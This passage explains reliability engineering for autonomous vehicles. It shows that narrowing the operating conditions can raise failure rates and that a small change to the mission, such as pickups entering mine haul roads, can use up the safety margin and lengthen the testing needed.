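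Narrowing a mission can make a system fail more often. A proof that covers every speed up to 120 kilometres an hour also covers every speed up to 80, but an average failure rate for the whole mission may not hold for part of it. Suppose a fleet of cars fails once in a million hours, spends a tenth of its time in rain, and has all its failures there. If the company then runs the cars only in rain, they will fail once in 100,000 hours.

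A change that looks small in the mission description can also use up most of a safety margin. Suppose the mine lets contractors' pickups onto its haul roads, and unexpected vehicles now get in a truck's path once an hour instead of once in 1,000 hours. To keep the same level of risk, each truck may fail in only one encounter in 100 million instead of one in 100,000. The staged tests would then take more than a century instead of six weeks. Building the pickups their own road would probably be cheaper than looking for a new architecture.
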